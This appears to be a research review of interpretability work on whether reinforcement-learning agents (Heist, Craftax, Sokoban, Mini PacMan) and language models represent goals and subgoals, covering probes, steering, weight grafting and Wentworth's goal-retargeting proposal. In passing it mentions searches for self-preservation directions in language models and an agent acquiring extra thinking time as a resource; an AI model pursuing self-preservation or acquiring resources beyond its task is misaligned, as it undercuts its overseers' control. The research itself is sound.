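Nearly all the Heist results come from one network at one point in its training. The researchers also saw spatial gating at other points, but the roles of particular channels changed, so a list of 13 channels from one version may be out of date in the next.

### A means to the gem, or just a fixed order?

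Everything the Heist agent does in training is consistent with following a simple list: blue key, green key, red key, gem. An agent following this list would not need to represent that keys open locks. The list would also explain the agent's 93% preference for the blue key in a maze without locks, and why an offset moves it on to the next item.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) gives a simpler example of an agent that doesn't need to learn the connection between a key and a door. The agent moves left or right along a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, and is told where it is and whether it has the key. It has to fetch the key at position 0 and then open the door at position 6. In training it always starts at position 2, so an agent that moves efficiently reaches position 3 only after it has fetched the key. From there on, it can ignore whether it has the key and keep going right. If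 it starts at position 6 instead, it tries to open the door without the key.

The equivalent for Heist would be to change which keys are useful while leaving everything else as similar as possible. An agent that uses keys as a means and an agent that follows a list should then behave differently:

| Change to the maze | Keys as a means | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the blue lock but leave the blue key | Skips the blue key | Fetches the blue key |
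| Give the agent a blue key and leave another in the maze | Goes to the blue lock | Fetches the second blue key |
| Put the green lock before the blue one | Fetches the green key first | Fetches the blue key first |

The Heist agent would probably follow the list, given what it did in the cross maze. But that wouldn't prove that its network doesn't represent keys as a means, because its training never included a useless key. It would be fairer to test a new agent trained on levels in which some keys have no lock. Such levels would have to be fairly common, since the agents Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained by the ordinary method needed surplus keys in about 10% of their levels.

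If the new agent learned to skip useless keys, researchers could show it pictures of a blue key with its lock, the key alone and the lock alone, and compare its activations, much as in the keys-and-chests maze. They could then swap the activations of any promising neurons between the first two pictures, which should make the agent skip a key it needs or fetch one it doesn't.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* uses another design, in which an agent chooses among a purple key, a blue key and one key of some other colour, and the episode ends when it picks one up. For some rounds of training, the purple key earns a high reward and the others a low one. Then the blue key earns the high reward instead, and the two phases keep alternating. The keys look the same throughout, so a neuron whose response to a blue key rises and falls with these phases is unlikely to be just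 detecting blue.

Those keys earn reward directly, so by the usual convention they are final goals. In a Heist version, only the gem would earn reward, and the key that opens its lock would alternate between blue and purple. A neuron that represented blue keys as a means to the gem should be more active when blue opens the lock than when purple does, even if the picture is the same.

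## Can an agent pursue subgoals without representing them in its activations?

A network could fetch a key and then a gem using only responses stored in its weights, such as "if there is a blue key, step towards it". The Heist agent may work like this, but it has only a few objects to collect. The agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* has many more intermediate steps. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player fights monsters, gathers resources and crafts tools. The game rewards a series of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and making either pickaxe requires a crafting table, which is made from wood. An agent seeking iron therefore has a reason to look for wood.

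The agent is a transformer, the kind of network most language models use. It has about 5 million weights and reads a buffer of past observations, so it has some memory. The researcher trained it for a billion steps, hoping to find a goal inside it that could be replaced with another, as Wentworth has proposed doing with an agent's internal search. *Searching for Goals* also describes this work.

Craftax separates means from ends less cleanly than the keys-and-chests maze. The game rewards the agent the first time it gathers wood in an episode, so the first piece of wood is both a means and an end. Any further wood earns no reward and is useful only for making things.

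### Accurate probes and an equally accurate baseline

If the agent keeps track of its current goal, a probe might be able to read that goal from the agent's activations. The researcher trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. The inventory and the surroundings often make it clear what to do next. If the agent has a crafting table beside it, enough wood and no pickaxe, anyone who knows the game can guess that it will make a pickaxe next. The researcher also used the probes' weights as steering vectors, but this didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

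The researcher concluded that the activations contain no more information about goals than the observation does, and that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. A probe on the activations can outperform a probe on the input only if the network has made the information easier to read. In Craftax there is little to make easier, because the agent receives the game state as symbols instead of pixels, so a probe on the input can read the inventory directly. The Sokoban agent's future moves, by contrast, were hard to read from the raw board.

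The tie is some evidence that the agent's activations held no more information about its next goal than the current observation did. The agent could also use past observations, so a probe on its activations could have done better than a probe on the current observation. If the agent had decided earlier to look for coal, for example, and its surroundings didn't make this obvious, the activation probe should have done better at those moments. But such moments may be rare, and an average over all moments could hide the difference. Giving the observation to both probes, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend, would be a more sensitive test, especially in scenes where the observation leaves the next goal unclear.

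### When would a network need to represent a goal?

Craftax rewarded the same achievements throughout training, so the same actions were always best in a given situation with a given history. The agent could therefore learn to choose actions directly from its situation and history, without representing the goal as an intermediate step.

Representing a goal is more useful to a network when the same scene can call for different goals. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a transformer to predict the moves of expert agents that had to visit coloured squares in a certain order while ignoring others. The transformer saw the agents' observations and moves but was never told which squares they were heading for. To predict the next move, it had to infer an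 agent's subgoal from the path so far. Linear probes could decode the subgoal from the transformer's activations, and their predictions became more confident as the agent's moves gave more evidence of where it was going.

The team then controlled the transformer with a separate matrix U for each subgoal, which changed the activations e halfway through the network:

e′ = e + Ue

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the transformer complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it hadn't seen in training, with a high success rate. So a transformer can represent subgoals, and linear methods can find them when it does. However, the team trained each matrix on labelled examples to produce the right behaviour, so the matrices' success doesn't show that they act through the representation the probes detect.

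This result also makes the failed steering in Craftax less informative. In Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, the subgoal could be decoded with probes from the middle layers through to the last, but control worked best in the middle. A steering vector from a late layer might therefore fail even if the network represents the goal. The directions found by the Craftax probes may also have had little influence on later layers, a problem that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reduced in language models by restricting the probes.

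*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, suggests a useful intermediate test. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it in new examples of the same kind as the training examples. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers change whatever the property depends on. It is steerable if changing the activations changes what the model does. The Craftax probes passed the first test, and the steering vectors failed the third. To run the second, researchers could take away the agent's stone pickaxe just before it mines iron and check whether the probe now predicts that the agent will make another. This would expose probes that rely on accidental patterns, but a probe on the input might also pass, because the input shows that the pickaxe is gone.

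Another option is to compare networks that have different goals but receive the same input. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose compared three maze networks: one that seeks cheese, one that goes to the top right corner, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese better in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. When the maze also contained an irrelevant red gem, the cheese-seeking network kept about as much information about it as the random network did. This comparison shows which visible objects a network keeps track of, but it doesn't separate representing the cheese from having it as a goal.

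Testing the probes on networks known to contain a goal would also help. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes building small networks with a known reward inside them and testing whether probes can recover it. The planning in the first of these networks was very easy to find, but the speaker now considers them unrealistic. If probes failed on a more realistic version, their failure in Craftax would be only weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent its subgoals.

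### Copying a goal from one agent to another

The Craftax researcher had more success with the weights. The method, weight grafting, comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They wanted to know where a language model stores a skill, such as recognising whether a review is positive, that it picks up in a short period of extra training. To find out, they copied a few weights from the retrained model into the original one:

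grafted weight = m × retrained weight + (1 − m) × original weight

Here m is 1 for the copied weights and 0 for the rest. Copying about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, was enough to recover at least 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on each task.

The Craftax researcher applied this to goals in three steps.

1. Retrain the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, for example only for killing cows. During this training, penalise changes to the weights heavily.
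2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy the ones at the top of the list into the original agent. Leave the rest as they were.
3. Let the grafted agent play 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it collects.

The researcher did this for 12 rewards. Four were for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Ordinary Craftax rewards the agent the first time it does each of the first ten. The last two are closer to pure means, because placing stone helps the agent get around and explore.

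Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained one. The torch agent is the most interesting case for instrumental goals, because it has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table before it can make a torch. It earned no reward for gathering these materials during retraining, so the copied weights must either produce the intermediate steps or leave intact the original agent's tendency to take them.

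### Did the goal have a place before the graft?

The researcher set out to find "goal weights", which would compute how attractive different actions are for a particular goal. The small size of the grafts shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent has such weights.

Here is a constructed example. Suppose an agent scores two options, 1.0 for approaching a cow and 1.2 for approaching a stone, and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way:

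P(cow) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.45

Suppose retraining strengthens one connection from the agent's cow detector, adding 2 to the cow's score and raising the probability to about 0.86. Copying this weight into the original agent would make it likely to hunt cows, even though the weight had been only one of many connections between seeing and moving. Changing thousands of weights would have more complicated effects, but it could still work by strengthening existing reflexes.

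The penalty also favours small grafts. The researcher penalised the absolute size of each change, so the training minimised something like

loss on the new reward + λ × Σ|new weight − original weight|

Suppose that retraining has to raise a neuron's sum by 1 and can change two weights, the first multiplying an input of 2 and the second an input of 1. Changing only the first weight takes a change of 0.5, while changing only the second takes a change of 1. Any mixture takes a total change of more than 0.5, so a penalty on the absolute changes is smallest when only the first weight changes. A penalty on the squared changes is smallest when both weights change, by 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. An absolute penalty therefore concentrates the changes in few weights, whether or not the network had a separate place for the goal.

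When Panigrahi and colleagues retrained language models on one task with AdamW, a common training algorithm, they could not find small grafts that worked well until they added a small penalty on absolute changes in the weights. With a simpler training algorithm, small grafts worked well without the penalty. Even then, choosing the weights that had changed most worked poorly for very small grafts, and the team had to search for a better selection. The Craftax researcher got good results without such a search, probably because the heavy penalty had already kept most of the unimportant weights from changing.

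One of their results is more favourable to the idea of goal weights. When they trained a model on eight tasks at once, they found small grafts for the separate tasks even with AdamW and no penalty. They speculate that learning several tasks together encourages a model to keep its skills separate. The original Craftax agent also learned many tasks together, so it may have separated its skills to some extent too.

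The Craftax grafts can't show this, because they come from retraining on one reward at a time. *Multiple Streams of Knowledge Retrieval* (2025), which uses grafting to study how language models recall facts learned in extra training, describes grafting's aim as locating the mechanisms behind a change in behaviour. A researcher would have to change the original agent to find out where its interest in cows came from, for example by resetting the cow weights to their values from early in training. If the agent then killed fewer cows but mined as much coal as before, that would be good evidence that those weights were part of a cow goal.

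Another useful test would be to retrain the agent while allowing only 50,000 randomly chosen weights to change. If it learned to hunt cows equally well, the location of the original graft would not be special, just as the attention heads picked by a probe were not special in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

### What the overlaps mean

The researcher compared the 25,000 most-changed weights for each pair of rewards. Two random sets of this size would share about 125 weights, or 0.5%. The real sets overlapped notably, in ways that made intuitive sense. For example, the sets for zombies and skeletons shared many weights.

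The researcher attributes the overlap to the similar exploration, survival and combat skills needed to hunt either monster. This is plausible, but it suggests that the grafts contain skills as well as goals. If the grafts contained only a preference for one target over another, it wouldn't be clear why two rival targets should share so many weights.

The researcher repeated the retraining with the same reward and five different random seeds, which changed the game worlds the agent met. The five resulting sets of 25,000 weights also overlapped significantly, though we would expect almost no weight to appear in all five by chance. The researcher takes the overlap as evidence that at least some of these weights belong to the goal.

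But a better-than-chance result is weak evidence here, because some weights may change easily whatever the reward is. Something similar happens in language models. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights in the models studied, even without a penalty. When the same model was trained with two random seeds, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. The changes were spread fairly evenly over almost all layers, so a small share of the weights need not be in one place.

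In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models trained from the same language model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, of the weights that changed in either model of a pair, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They then rewrote some of the original model's weights without changing its outputs, and the overlap in the rewritten parts fell to the level expected by chance. This suggests that the starting model largely determines which weights training changes.

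The same could be true in Craftax, since all the retraining started from one agent. A fair test would check whether two runs with the same reward share more weights than two runs with different rewards. The researcher's two comparisons don't test this directly, because one counts the weights shared by two sets and the other counts those shared by all five. But some pairs of rewards share more weights than others, which suggests that the reward has some influence.

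Repeating the study on other agents would show whether any of the patterns are general. *MultiSTEVE-1s* offers 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT, an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft, with over 1,000 checkpoints from their training. The versions differ only in controlled sources of randomness. They can follow instructions, so researchers could give the same agent different goals in the same scene. VPT also mistook villagers standing under leaves for tree trunks and killed them.

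### Two goals at once

If each goal has its own weights, it should be possible to graft two goals into the same agent. The researcher tried this, averaging the values of any weights that appeared in both grafts, and measured how much of the first graft's benefit survived:

share retained = (reward with both grafts − original reward) / (reward with one graft − original reward)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the original agent kills one cow per episode, the agent with the cow graft kills five, and the agent with both cow and coal grafts kills four. The agent with both grafts keeps three of the four extra kills, so the share retained is 3/4. The agents with two grafts mostly pursued both goals.

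We should expect some loss even if the two sets of weights don't interfere, because an agent that spends time mining coal has less time for cows. A small loss is therefore good evidence that the grafts are compatible, but a large one is hard to interpret. Panigrahi and colleagues combined the grafts for groups of language tasks and kept around 70% of the gains, or around 80% after ten more training steps. Those tasks didn't compete for time, so the loss probably came from interference.

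An agent with compatible grafts could still be acting on reflexes. Strengthening its attraction to both cows and coal would make it go for whichever is nearby. The researcher leans towards this explanation and thinks that retraining for coal may just strengthen habits useful for gathering it. The researcher considers the results inconclusive on whether the agent has editable goals, but found no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected towards a new goal.

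Combining the two halves of the study could also give a better test. Given the same observations, the agent with the cow graft pursues something different from the original agent, but a probe on the observations would have to make the same prediction for both. If a probe trained on the original agent's activations predicted cows for the grafted agent without retraining, the activations would probably represent what the agent is about to pursue. If the probe kept predicting the original agent's next step, the graft may act only on later layers, or in a form that the probe can't read.

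### Subtracting a goal

Before the Craftax study, Jose had tried a more direct way of finding a goal in the weights. He trained a small agent on one reward for a long time, so that it knew its environment well, and then trained it on a second reward. He reasoned that the agent already knew how the environment worked, so the change in its weights might mostly represent its new objective. Subtracting this change from the first agent should then produce an agent that tries to avoid the second reward:

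reversed weights = first weights − (second weights − first weights)

He expected the subtraction to damage the agent's abilities, so he briefly trained the resulting agent on the first reward to repair them. The agent showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

One problem is that the second round of training probably changed the agent's skills along with any objective. Another is that opposite changes to a network's weights don't produce opposite behavior. Many neurons output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training on the second reward raises such a neuron's weight from 0.2 to 1.0, subtracting that change from the original weight gives −0.6. The neuron then outputs zero when its input is positive, so an agent that used it to approach an object would lose the attraction without gaining an aversion. The repair training may also have undone some of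 the reversal.

Jose suggested training copies of the agent on many unrelated rewards and averaging the weight changes, so that changes specific to one reward would cancel out. The average might reveal weights involved in switching to any new goal. This would not work for an agent whose goals are separate sets of reflexes, a possibility he also raised, because no weights would be involved in every change of goal.

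### An agent that switches between keys

The purple and blue key experiment in *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* was designed to encourage a shared location of this kind. The two rewards alternated so often that an agent might do best by changing only which key it prefers. The agent moved around a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. It earned almost 1 for the right key and 0.1 for a wrong one, and lost 1 if it hit the obstacle.

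The reward changed after every 15 rounds of practice. By the end of most phases, the agent averaged a reward between 0.9 and 0.95, with similar results across ten random seeds. At the start of training, it had needed more than 15 rounds to do this well with either key, so it must have kept something useful from one phase to the next. The researcher guesses that the network has a separate, modular representation of its goal.

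However, the agent may simply have kept its skills. Turning, approaching a key and avoiding the obstacle are the same for both colours, so it only had to relearn which colour to approach. Each phase gave it plenty of practice at this, since 15 rounds of 512 steps in 32 copies of the game come to 245,760 steps. Its performance with blue keys also fell during each purple phase and had to recover afterwards, as we would expect if training kept overwriting the preference.

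The observation didn't show which key was currently worth more, and the network had no memory. Its preference for blue or purple therefore had to be stored in its weights. That preference might still affect the activations, but the network couldn't switch goals from one move to the next.

The researcher published these results before starting to search for the goal inside the network. A natural first step would be to copy weights from an agent at the end of a blue phase into one at the end of a purple phase. The researcher hoped to do something like this if a more ambitious plan failed. That plan was to edit the agent to collect yellow keys, which it was never specially rewarded for collecting. This would be a stronger result than the Craftax grafts, because grafting requires an agent already trained to pursue the new goal.

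## Do agents that plan ahead represent their intermediate steps?

If a network works out its own intermediate steps, changing its final goal might be enough to change them all. For example, a maze agent that could plan towards any goal would fetch keys when its goal was to open chests and ignore them when its goal was to reach the exit. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a method like this, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's general-purpose search process, find where its target is stored, and replace that target with another goal, expressed in the network's internal concepts.

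The proposal assumes that training produces such a search process, and that the network's concepts are close enough to human ones for researchers to pick out the goal they want. If both assumptions hold, the method would keep the network from pursuing a goal its designers didn't choose. The designers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

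### Would the search still work with another goal?

Most of the debate below Wentworth's post is about shortcuts. A search program can't check every possible plan, so it has to guess which ones are promising. A*, a standard method for finding routes, gives each square n that it reaches a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the square, and h(n), the heuristic, estimates how many steps remain. The program continues from the square with the lowest score, so with a good heuristic it can avoid exploring most of the maze.

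Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the heuristics in a trained network would probably be specific to its goal, so replacing the goal without changing the heuristics would misdirect the search. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a quick estimate of the distance between any two points, wherever the goal is. He suggested that instrumentally convergent subgoals might also be heuristics of this kind, since they help with many goals.

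Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the network repeatedly calls a search routine on different subproblems. In the other, the whole network is a search for one goal, so training favours shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth had the first design in mind, and said that only the outermost search would need a new goal, because that search would continue to set the subproblems. Shah accepted that a network could work like this, but still expected search to play a minor role in trained systems compared with task-specific skills.

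Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the heuristics would help little and its table of solved endgames would be useless. So an agent might adopt a new goal and pursue it badly.

### A map of future pushes

Sokoban is a good game for studying planning because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and another 10 for completing the level, and loses 0.01 per step. There is no reward for pushing a box part of the way, so moving it through the squares along its route is useful only for getting it to a target.

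The agent's network has three layers with memory, each with 32 channels, and runs through all three three times before every move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

Bush and colleagues probed for both the agent's next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could be very accurate by always predicting that. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe detects most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. For the four push directions, small probes of 160 weights scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the second layer. Equivalent probes on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the other.

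That baseline is weak because it used the contents of only one square, which are a poor predictor of what will happen there. A fairer comparison is between probes that also used the eight surrounding squares. These scored 0.40 to 0.42 on the board and 0.93 to 0.94 on the activations. The network had evidently gathered information about distant walls, boxes and targets and stored the result in its activations at the relevant square.

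The agent could also have stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". To test this, the team trained much larger probes on a whole layer to predict each of the agent's next ten moves. These probes did only moderately better than probes trained on the board itself. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as a map, which records that a box will move right from a certain square but not that this will be the fifth move.

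### How the plan grows

The researchers decoded the map repeatedly during the first few steps of an episode and saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. Often several routes grew at once. Some early routes were impossible, for instance because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and were replaced by longer routes that worked.

The team also added a wall across a planned route mid-episode. In all five examples they show, the old route disappeared from the map and a new one formed. This is a little like removing the chests from the keys maze, because the plan no longer included pushes that had become useless. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones.

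A set of hand-made levels tests this more systematically. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a reward of 1 but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent has to push the box out of the way first, which earns nothing and is useful only for later moves.

The agent often got this wrong unless the researchers made it wait before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute. It needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan extends backward from the far end and affects the first push only once it reaches the entrance.

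### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues changed the map to test whether the agent follows it. They added the probes' weights for each answer, such as "right" or "never", as steering vectors to the activations at chosen squares.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

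| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same magnitude as the real ones, but their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation was about as large as the average, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. This is probably because anything that disrupts the short route leaves the long one as the best alternative. When the team left out the "never" part, the edits were less successful, especially those to the agent's path. Part of the effect therefore comes from closing off a route, much like clamping three arms of the cross maze in Heist.

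The agent solved none of a new set of 200 corridor levels without extra time. In one experiment, the researchers edited only a later step, by marking the target at the entrance as a square the agent would step onto on its way into the corridor. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way first and solved the level. Changing the later step had changed the earlier step that made it possible, as we would expect if the agent works out its means from its ends.

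The mechanism may be quite local, though. A square can't be both a passage and a box's final position, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts around the second layer. A rule against conflicting uses of a square would produce the same result without any general representation of what the first push is for.

### Is there a pointer to the next box?

A map of pushes covers the whole level. An agent might also keep track of its current subgoal, such as the box it is dealing with now. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for both in a similar agent. They tested it on a standard set of hard levels instead of hand-made ones, and measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

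| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the best-case box-push result, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. The average is lower partly because the agent tended to resist pushes that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

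The next box is the closest thing here to a variable for the current subgoal. A probe could read it fairly easily, but changing it hardly affected the agent. Perhaps the agent has no such variable and its next box follows from the map. Or the probe may have picked up activations that correlate with the next box without controlling it, in which case a better edit might work.

The agent also has a habit that seems to give it time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps of a level, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual while it walked. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Filan, who interviewed one of the researchers,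 pointed out that time to think is a resource an AI can acquire. The agent need not represent gaining time as a goal, because a reflex to keep moving safely while the plan is unfinished would produce the same behavior.

### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read the plan without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as maps of future movements. For example, one channel is active at squares from which the agent will push a box down, and another at squares from which it will push a box right.

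Some of these channels represent roughly the next ten steps, and others represent later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first, then passes it to a short-term channel. The network can therefore represent an intermediate step well before the agent acts on it.

To check the labels, the team erased what the channels carried over from one step to the next, while letting the network recompute them from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, reduced the number by 41.3%.

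Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. The success rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for box movements and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movements. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The low score for the next box could have the same cause, so it isn't strong evidence that the agent lacks a current subgoal.

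### Weights that extend it

The team then examined the kernels, small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. Suppose a box is on the first of five squares in a row and the target is on the fifth, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified terms, the picture of the board first activates the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. One kernel then extends the route forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3, which joins the two halves.

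Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it, so another can develop. When the researchers made the negative values at one wall positive, the planned route went straight through the wall. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Removing the connections between the channels for two such directions left both routes active.

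This account was detailed enough to guide a useful edit to the weights. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the routes let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15. The team found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained separately, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one network, as the Heist results may be.

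These agents represent intermediate steps in their activations and act on them, whereas the Craftax study found no sign that its agent did so. The difference may come from the games as much as from the networks. In his interview with Filan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Taufeeque studies, contrasted Sokoban with the cheese maze. A mouse that takes a wrong turn in the maze can go back, so its training puts less pressure on it to plan than Sokoban does.

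### Where is the goal?

The map shows the agent's plan for where to push each box, but Wentworth's proposal requires a place that determines the goal of those pushes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each possible plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't compare complete plans and choose the best. Garriga-Alonso told Filan that he had expected planning to involve scoring each possible future and acting on the highest score, and that this picture may have been wrong.

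In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels themselves work somewhat like values. Targets contribute positive activation, obstacles contribute negative activation, and the network follows the route with the stronger activation. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

However, one of their experiments shows that these values contain little of the goal. The agent loses reward with every step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually does. The researchers gave it the beginnings of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The agent apparently favors short routes because it usually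 completes them first, and the strength of the activations doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. This was a single level, but if it is typical, there is no stored penalty that someone could change to make the agent prefer long routes.

The rest of the goal seems to be built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. An editor could try activating the target channels at an empty square. If a route then extended backward from that square, the agent might push a box there, much as the mouse walked to places where channel 55 falsely signalled cheese. But it would still be trying to put boxes on targets. Making it push boxes into corners, or keep them off targets, would probably require different weights. That would make the agent closer to Shah's second design, a search shaped around one goal, than to the general routine Wentworth hopes to find.

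Sokoban can't settle the matter, because every level has the same final goal. Garriga-Alonso said that training had selected strongly for that goal and that, with no other goal to switch to, the network didn't need a replaceable one. A better test would be to train an agent on levels with red and blue targets, briefly show it one colour at the start of each episode, and reward it only for that colour, so that it has to remember which to pursue. If researchers swapped the activations that carry this memory between two episodes with identical boards but different rewarded colours, the agent's whole plan should switch to the other colour, including which boxes it moves out of the way.

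Bush and colleagues have preliminary results from Mini PacMan, a game that comes closer to this. The agent earns 1 point for each piece of food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for a ghost, but it can eat ghosts only in the 20 turns after it takes a pill. A pill is therefore partly an end in itself and partly a means to eating ghosts. The paths they decoded often led to a pill or, once the ghosts were edible, to a ghost. They couldn't tell whether the network represents the direction of each step or only the squares the agent will visit, and they report no attempts to edit these plans. If the agent treats pills as a means, its plans should lead to them less often in mazes without ghosts, where a pill is worth only its own 2 points.

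## Do language models have neurons for reward or for goals?

The Sokoban agent had the same goal on every board, but a user can give a language model a new goal in each prompt, such as solving an equation, playing a game or crossing a grid. Many language models are also trained with reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text, often with a reward for each correct answer. Researchers have therefore looked for neurons that track reward, and for directions in the models' activations that correspond to drives such as self-preservation. They have found neurons that predict success, but much less evidence of neurons that represent a model's goal.

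A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Xu and colleagues count each number as a neuron. They describe "value neurons", which predict whether the model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons", which signal that its chances of doing so have just improved or worsened.

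### The temporal-difference error

Dopamine neurons in animals' brains respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The corresponding quantity in reinforcement learning is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This same score can reinforce a maze agent's step onto a key before the agent has opened any chest. V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values before and after the step, and r is the reward for that step.

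Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting (γ = 1). It starts with an even chance of success, so the value is 0.5. In the first step it finds a promising method, which raises the value to 0.8. In the second step it gives the correct answer, and the value drops to 0 because no further reward is possible.

First step: δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

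Second step: δ = 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2

If the answer had been wrong, the second error would have been −0.8. A value of 0.8 means 80% of such attempts succeed, so the errors in the second step average 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. Accurate estimates still produce errors on single attempts, but they cancel out over many attempts.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on the hidden states of one layer. The probe estimates the value after every token and is trained to minimise the squared TD errors. Because the only reward comes at the end, this training pushes the last estimate towards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each earlier estimate towards the one that follows it. After pruning, the probe still worked with fewer than 1% of the neurons.

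The researchers point out that the probability of success is a single number, so a few neurons could in principle hold it. But a network could also spread that number across all its neurons, so a small set is possible but not guaranteed.

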